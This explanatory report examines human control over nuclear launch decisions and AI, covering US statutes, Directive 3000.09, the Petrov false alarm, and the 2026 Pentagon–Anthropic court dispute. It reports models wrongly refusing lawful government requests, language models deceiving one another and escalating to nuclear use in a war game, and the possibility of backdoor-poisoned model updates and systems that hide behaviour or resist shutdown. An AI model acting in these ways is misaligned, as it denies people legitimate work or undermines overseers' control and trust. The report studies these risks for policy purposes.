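Strong links and coded switches can stop a nuclear weapon from going off by accident or in the wrong hands, but nuclear-armed states leave the decision to use it to people. Their rule is that no weapon goes off until a person has taken a positive action, such as giving an order or turning a key.

Officials often shorten the rule to keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different jobs. The human may make the decision by examining the evidence, considering the alternatives (including waiting) and giving an order. They may have to approve each action after a machine has picked the target, selected the evidence and drawn up the options. Or they may only be able to veto an action that the machine will otherwise carry out.

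The difference between requiring a human decision and allowing only a human veto matters most when nobody answers. If the person in charge is out of reach 5% of the time, a system that needs an order will fail to respond to 5% of real attacks, which is an "always" failure. A system that acts unless someone vetoes it will act on 5% of false alarms unchecked, which is a "never" failure. The Soviet Perimeter system combined the two, since officers in a bunker had to act, but silence from the leadership was part of what authorized them.

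Approval is harder to judge because it satisfies the rule on paper no matter how carefully the human checks the recommendation. An approver who checks each recommendation against other evidence might catch nine mistakes in ten. After 500 sound recommendations in a row, the same person may just glance at the screen and catch one in ten.

### What governments have promised

Congress put the rule into law in December 2024, in section 1638 of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. Nor should it compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine, which matter more now that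 software can imitate a president's voice.

Section 1638 states a policy but imposes no ban, penalty or duty to report. Congress used the same section to welcome AI as a way to secure early warning networks and make planning more efficient. It accepted AI in work that informs the decision, as long as people carried the decision out.

A month earlier, President Biden and President Xi Jinping had met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding, and neither government offered the other a way to check it. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that advises a general, so compliance would be hard to verify.

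Earlier American promises covered more. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions (quoted in Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Britain, France and the United States used almost the same wording that year in a paper for a United Nations (UN) conference. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, points out that their paper does not mention AI (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

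| Text | What it reserves for people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy of the Biden administration |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement of national policies |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not binding |
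| Section 1638, December 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in an act of Congress |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not law as of mid-November 2026 |

The word "informing" in the 2022 formula makes the most difference for AI. A program that sorts satellite images for signs of a launch informs a decision without making or executing it. The 2022 formula requires a person to be involved at that stage, but the Biden–Xi statement would allow machines to do all the informing. According to Shanahan, the first draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained the 2022 formula. The published version, which sixty countries have since endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

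In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a new memorandum on AI in national security. It rescinds the one Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in the president's nuclear decisions. Section 1638 still stands, because a president cannot rescind a statute. Military leaders have also kept repeating the principle of human control. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and that his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

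In late 2025, a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia, which have the most nuclear weapons, voted against it, so they have accepted the principle of human decision only in their own statements.

Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records a now-defunct bill that would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. The AI Guardrails Act goes further. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), it would keep the launch decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Taken literally, that would also exclude generals, which would rule out any predelegation of the kind Eisenhower approved.

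The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 categorically prohibits using AI or autonomous technology for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Under the draft, a president would have to make the decision personally but could choose from a list of targets that software had compiled.

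### One decision for many strikes

The Pentagon has a looser standard for other weapons. It issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and updated it in 2023. The directive requires that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains that the standard calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). For example, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A single decision may therefore cover a dozen strikes, some on targets nobody had seen when the order was given.

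The directive distinguishes weapons by who chooses the target. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two because it can select its own targets, but a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the semi-autonomous category to a human "in" the loop and the supervised one to a human "on" it.

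How an army uses a weapon can matter as much as what the weapon can do. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop" because the drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. That human decision depends on design choices and procedure, and an army under pressure could drop it without buying a new drone.

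The boundary between categories is also blurred. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A tank driving across country at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation also approved an attack on any tank in that area.

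An order to an AI agent has the same weakness, because one decision about a goal covers hundreds of later choices. In this respect, Directive 3000.09 is a closer model for AI agents than the nuclear rule, which works partly because a president would make very few nuclear decisions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking a day's actions takes 83 hours. Someone has to choose which actions a person should decide on individually, and the directive gives little guidance on that. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and recommend courses of action, because its definitions concern weapons.

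Since the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, much depends on who reviews each weapon. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

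The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed the directive in late July. By then the directive had become part of a public argument, because the Pentagon had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic in February over the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models.

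The Senate committee's draft would spell out more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. But this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

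Some of these requirements develop the principle that AI should be "governable", the last of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under this principle, engineers should build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

A governable system can start each action without anyone's permission, provided that someone can notice a problem and switch the system off. This safeguard may be enough for a program that sorts supplies, since a wrong delivery can be returned. It is of little use once a missile has left its silo, and it assumes that the system does not hide its behaviour or resist being switched off.

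### Petrov and the false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early warning satellites indicated incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had shown only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

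Petrov, whom people often cite as the best argument for keeping a human in the loop, had no authority to launch weapons. His job was to inform the people who did. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software, its leaders would still have made the decision themselves, but with a false report and only a few minutes to act. The Biden–Xi statement supports human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not require a human to assess the warnings that leaders receive.

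Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries about using AI for early warning. Engineers would have to train the system mostly on simulated data because there is no dataset of real nuclear attacks. An enemy might deceive or hack it. If commanders trusted it completely, they might remove the watch officers. Even if the officers stayed, they might develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer and stop looking for errors.

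A better machine does not necessarily solve this problem, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an officer who sees an alarm should put the chance of a real attack at about 1%.

If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real, a great improvement but still too low to justify nuclear war. False alarms would come about once in 270 years, so the officer on duty would probably never have seen one, and neither would anyone who trained that officer. Their experience would give them no reason to doubt the system, even though its next alarm would be as likely to be false as real.

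A second source of evidence helps more. Suppose the original system also had ground radar, with the same error rates but with faults unrelated to the satellites'. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 90%. But if a single AI model interprets the data from both, one mistake in the model can produce both alarms. A person who sees only the model's conclusion may not realize that they have lost the independent check.

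AI could also make Petrov's job easier. Horowitz expects good algorithms to prevent some of the mistakes that tired, angry and poorly trained people make. He also suggests that software might recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. If it saved two minutes, a president who would have had eight minutes would have ten. But a command that adopts AI to "accelerate" its decisions may expect the president to decide two minutes sooner instead of using the extra time to think.

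He expects trust in the technology to change as it matures. People tend to expect too much of a new system, then distrust it after failures, even when it has become better than they think. If things go well, they eventually trust it about as much as it deserves. Automation bias is most dangerous at the start. With early warning systems, people may never reach the last stage, because real tests are so rare that they have little chance to correct their expectations.

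### Advice that shapes the decision

Shanahan agrees that people must make the launch decision, and thinks a ban on AI making it is fairly easy to write. He worries more about everything that happens beforehand. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. A launch rule mainly covers the last two, but AI can also affect the first three.

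The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them, so there is no single nuclear system to inspect. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a serious error in a crisis, the chance of at least one such error would be almost 10%. Shanahan fears that one model's error could become another's input and grow on the way to the president. The leaders who receive the resulting information might not know that AI had played any part.

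He recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that the military trace how AI in conventional systems might influence a nuclear decision. In September 2025, he wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought indirect use was "all but certain". Disclosure would at least help a president know which reports to question, though it would be less useful if every report carried the same notice.

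Shanahan considers AI agents an enormous risk to nuclear operations because they can act without direct supervision and may learn over time. He expects enforcing limits on what an agent must not do to be much harder than directing it toward a task. For example, forbidding an agent to send a launch order is easy, but the agent may still make a launch more likely by moving aircraft, changing the alert level or rewriting an intelligence summary.

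A war game from King's College London offers some evidence about how language models behave in this role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a series of crises. On each turn a model considered the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, and the two did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

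The models played 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also tried to deceive each other, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the scenario set a deadline, which is worrying because a warning of incoming missiles also sets a deadline.

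These numbers do not show that a model would recommend nuclear war to a real president. Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Payne's scenarios and list of actions also shaped the models' choices, and human players in the same game might have escalated too. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

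The game also had no human decision rule, since the models acted as leaders. A fairer test of the rule would give human players advice from different models and measure how often they changed their minds. If an adviser never proposes backing down, a leader may not think of it, even with full authority to choose it. Staff can reduce this risk by asking several people who have not seen the model's list to propose options.

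### Would a government let a machine launch?

Many people doubt that any leader would hand the launch decision to a machine, and Horowitz gives good reasons for this doubt. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, and a machine that launches by itself would take away the most important one. Armed forces want weapons that work and stay under control, and they already hesitate to adopt AI they cannot fully test. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew in the new B-21 because he liked having "the man in the loop".

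History partly supports this view. Eisenhower's predelegation relied on generals, and even Perimeter, by most accounts, left the last step to officers. But Russia, which Horowitz calls "admittedly a large caveat", has also worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years.

He mainly argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. A country with submarines that nobody can find can wait and check a warning, but one that expects to lose its weapons in the first half hour may want to automate early warning, delegate authority in advance or launch before the enemy's missiles land. All three measures serve the "always" demand, so better submarines may do more to keep humans in charge than another promise to do so.

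AI could weaken this confidence, because drones and sensors that track missile launchers or submarines would make a second strike less certain. Horowitz doubts they could track these forces reliably any time soon. A mobile launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres from its last known position after half an hour, and an attacker would have to find and destroy many launchers almost at once. Small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. These are good reasons to expect hidden forces to survive, but a government that fears its submarines are visible may automate anyway.

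Horowitz's argument covers only AI built for specific tasks, not AGI. His reasons for optimism include thorough testing and an army's wish to control its weapons, but these protect less well against a general-purpose system that many departments have already adopted for other work. Such a system could shape the launch decision without any leader signing an order to delegate it. It might write most of the reports on which the decision rests, and people might stop asking for any others.

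### What the Pentagon has to do about AGI

In Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the secretary of defence to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare the Pentagon for AGI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-highest officers of most of the armed services. AGORA reproduces the section in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

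The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, study what rivals are doing and propose defences against their systems. The act does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed human abilities at any task. Under a strict reading of that definition, the Pentagon could wait a long time before deciding that the policy applied. The act partly avoids this problem by also covering systems that approach AGI.

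Section 1535's wording on human control is weaker than the nuclear rule. The strategy must include guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess how people could override AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls". The section reserves no decision for a person. That may be sensible for a technology with thousands of uses, but it leaves the committee to work out which uses need a stricter rule.

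The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee continues until the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or held a meeting, although the law did not require an announcement. They also note that the committee has no budget or staff of its own, and that meeting quarterly might allow only three or four meetings before the report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans. Such attention from Congress may matter, because busy officials can easily pass the work to subordinates who have no power to settle disagreements.

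Section 1533 deals with AI that the Pentagon already uses. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer must develop a common framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues warn that developers will release many new models before then.

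The definition of a "major" system leaves a gap because it covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year, among other conditions. A program that drafts nuclear options for 40 planners would not need the assessment, while a widely used office assistant might. Counting users is a sensible way to find common software but a poor guide to danger. Congress could close the gap by adding any system that informs a decision on nuclear use, however many people use it.

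The Pentagon's leaders have put speed first. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that schedules repairs, where a mistake costs money and someone can correct it. The argument is much less convincing for a system that could help start a war, because moving quickly does not make up for an error that nobody can undo.

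The fiscal 2027 act could tighten the rules for weapons. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's draft sets more detailed standards and would, for the first time, make the ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons binding. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would also ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The committee would thus keep a strict standard for nuclear launch and a flexible one for other uses of lethal force.

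The bill has been hard to pass this year for reasons unrelated to AI. A vote to begin Senate debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

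## Who can withhold the weapon: warhead custody and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Custody of a weapon means physical possession of it and is separate from the authority to order its use. Someone with neither may still be able to block the weapon, as a headquarters does when it holds the code for a locked bomb stored at a distant base. In the late 1940s the United States deliberately gave custody and authority to different people. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, went to court over whether a supplier could block a system that the armed forces already had.

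### Civilian custody of the first warheads

Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the country's bombs, along with the laboratories and factories that made them. Five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran the commission. The armed forces had the aircraft and crews but no bombs, although the act let the president order the commission to hand weapons over to them.

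In practice, military units guarded the storage sites and supplied the teams that would assemble the bombs. A small AEC staff had legal possession and inspected the stockpile. Soldiers could probably have taken the weapons by force, but they could not have taken them by mistake or while claiming to follow routine.

Military leaders asked for custody several times, arguing that a handover during a surprise attack would waste time, that crews needed to handle the weapons in peacetime, and that a commander should not depend on another agency for his ammunition. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the bombs still needed scientists to look after them and that possession was part of civilian control. In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman sided with Lilienthal. According to the diary of his defence secretary, James Forrestal, Truman did not want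 to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop one".

The argument about readiness was fairly weak in 1948, because a trained team needed about two days to assemble a bomb, so a few hours' delay at the storage site would have mattered little. It was much stronger by the late 1950s, when bombers with sealed weapons stood ready to take off within 15 minutes. A delay of a few hours would have kept them on the ground until an attack was over.

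Custody passed to the military in stages:

- In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the armed forces keep bombs without their nuclear cores overseas.
- In April 1951 he released nine cores to the Air Force for possible use in the Far East.
- In 1952 he approved military custody of weapons overseas and of some at home.
- Under Eisenhower, most of the stockpile went to the military.
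- In 1967 President Johnson ended the civilian custody that remained.

The move to sealed weapons sped this up. While the core was separate, the AEC could keep it and let the military store the rest of the bomb. The commission kept custody of the most powerful sealed weapons for a few more years by appointing military officers as its custodians, so each of these officers answered to both organisations. The stockpile had also grown from about 50 weapons at the time of Truman's decision to more than 31,000 in 1967, far too many for a small civilian staff to hand out in an emergency.

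Permissive action links (PALs) later restored some central control without moving the weapons. They mostly shifted control up the chain of command, because military headquarters held many of the codes.

The armed forces still depend on a civilian supplier, the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work and builds and maintains the warheads. Modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by about 5.5% a year, so a warhead that the military holds for decades needs fresh tritium to keep working.

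### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not contest.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these models were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would pick and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in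 July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. The law does not clearly forbid either excluded use. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, and Anthropic argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

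Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

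### The disputed missile-defence conversation

One exchange during the negotiations resembles a request for a launch code. In February the *Washington Post* reported an unnamed defence official's account of it. According to the official, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and the company would work something out. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

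Michael's later declaration to the court was more general. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a ten-minute call would take a third of that time. If Anthropic really proposed such a call for missile defence, the Pentagon was right to object. But the call would have been to get permission under a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so a commander who skipped the call would have risked a legal dispute but could still have used the model.

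The contract could still do harm. Officers generally follow the rules their lawyers give them, and one who is unsure whether a use is allowed may wait for an answer. The Pentagon's own staff would then cause the delay, even with the software working normally.

### A refusal that nobody can unlock

The Pentagon has a better argument about what Anthropic trains into the model. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building in restrictions that stop Claude from doing certain tasks. Some are specific, such as a bar on helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from training Claude to follow a constitution, a document of principles that the model has to weigh against one another. According to Katsas, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government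 users asked.

Refusing a legitimate request can be an always failure. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By Lin's account, the CDC was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody had acted maliciously. A health agency studying a dangerous disease may ask questions that look like those of someone planning to spread it, and a model can refuse both.

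Suppose that a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 1,000 and that an operation involves 500 requests. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is about 39%. A human planner can rephrase the request or ask a colleague, but an AI agent working alone overnight may stop halfway through, and the people who need its results may not find out until morning. A second copy of the same model would probably refuse too, which makes this a common-cause failure. A model from another company is a better backup, unless its developer has trained it to refuse the same things.

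Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. A general can plan around a known limit, such as an aircraft's range, more easily than around a model's judgement about whether a request is acceptable. The military also has less warning if Claude is built into a contractor's product.

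Restrictions may also be hidden. Hegseth's formal decision in March relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped most of this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to fail or misbehave in certain situations.

Anthropic later gave people a reason to worry about hidden limits. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a covert restriction on using the model for AI research, then reversed the policy almost immediately, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The restriction had nothing to do with weapons and came too late to have influenced Hegseth's decision, but it is an example of a supplier limiting a product without telling its customers.

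### Anthropic's case

In response to the claim about sabotage during an operation, Anthropic says it has no kill switch for a deployed model. Its head of public sector declared that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not update itself. Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and can decline to install. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

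Judge Lin also rejected the argument about poisoned updates, because the government had not explained why the Pentagon's tests would miss them. The ruling was fair on the evidence before her, but the technical worry is reasonable. Suppose only 1 in 100,000 typical requests triggers a failure. Testers who try 10,000 such requests have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and a saboteur could choose a much rarer trigger.

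The government conceded, however, that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. If the Pentagon is concerned that suppliers can hide things in models, it needs better tests for every supplier's models. Its specific complaint about Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

Anthropic's main argument for excluding autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's operational expertise. Suppose a model mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. A group of drones that examines 5,000 civilian vehicles would identify about five as targets. If no person checks the targets, those errors become unintended attacks, which are failures on the "never" side of the dilemma.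 A supplier that knows about such a weakness and says nothing would be far more dangerous than one that writes it into the contract.

The surveillance exclusion is harder to defend as a purely technical warning. Anthropic did give one technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also said that AI can undermine democratic values in some cases, and this objection would apply even if the model worked perfectly. The Pentagon's complaint that a company was setting policy for the government is therefore stronger here.

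Anthropic's openness still counts in its favour, because a saboteur would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The company stated both limits in advance, negotiated over them for months and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10, in response to attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 law, section 4713 of title 41, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology that an agency buys. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims in California.

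On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

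On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that section 3252 targets covert acts, so its definition does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law also requires considering less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. The government admitted that no law let Hegseth bar contractors from doing any business with the company.

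Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it posed a greater risk. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for cybersecurity. Lin did not think any of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

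She saw a similar contradiction in Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security. This point is less convincing, because a product can be essential and its supplier unreliable, and an army has most reason to worry when both are true. The six-month transition also makes sense if removing Claude overnight would have disrupted operations. It is harder to explain why anyone would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying new models.

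On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing he said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

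The two courts also interpreted one incident differently. During a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude. Katsas saw this as part of a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, and thought it left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon acted against the company. The incident suggests that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the contract, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would interfere with the model.

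On free speech, Katsas relied mainly on timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of his opinion. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it work anyway. Hegseth acted only when the company rejected a contract term. But as Lin pointed out, the two exclusions had also been in place for two years without trouble. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized it, so the dates alone cannot show whether Hegseth was punishing the refusal or the criticism.

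Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorise the action against Anthropic. She therefore did not need to decide whether the action violated the company's right to free speech. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

Both rulings could be right about their own statute, because one statute refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person." Yet both laws list sabotage and malicious tampering first, which suggests that Congress had something worse in mind than a restrictive contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for important parts of its reading and that Congress's own words point to other threats. The majority's reading is stronger for trained refusals, because those do affect how the product works. Even then, "manipulate" is an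 odd word for a restriction that the supplier has disclosed.

The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers, because most software has built-in limits and many licences forbid some uses. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

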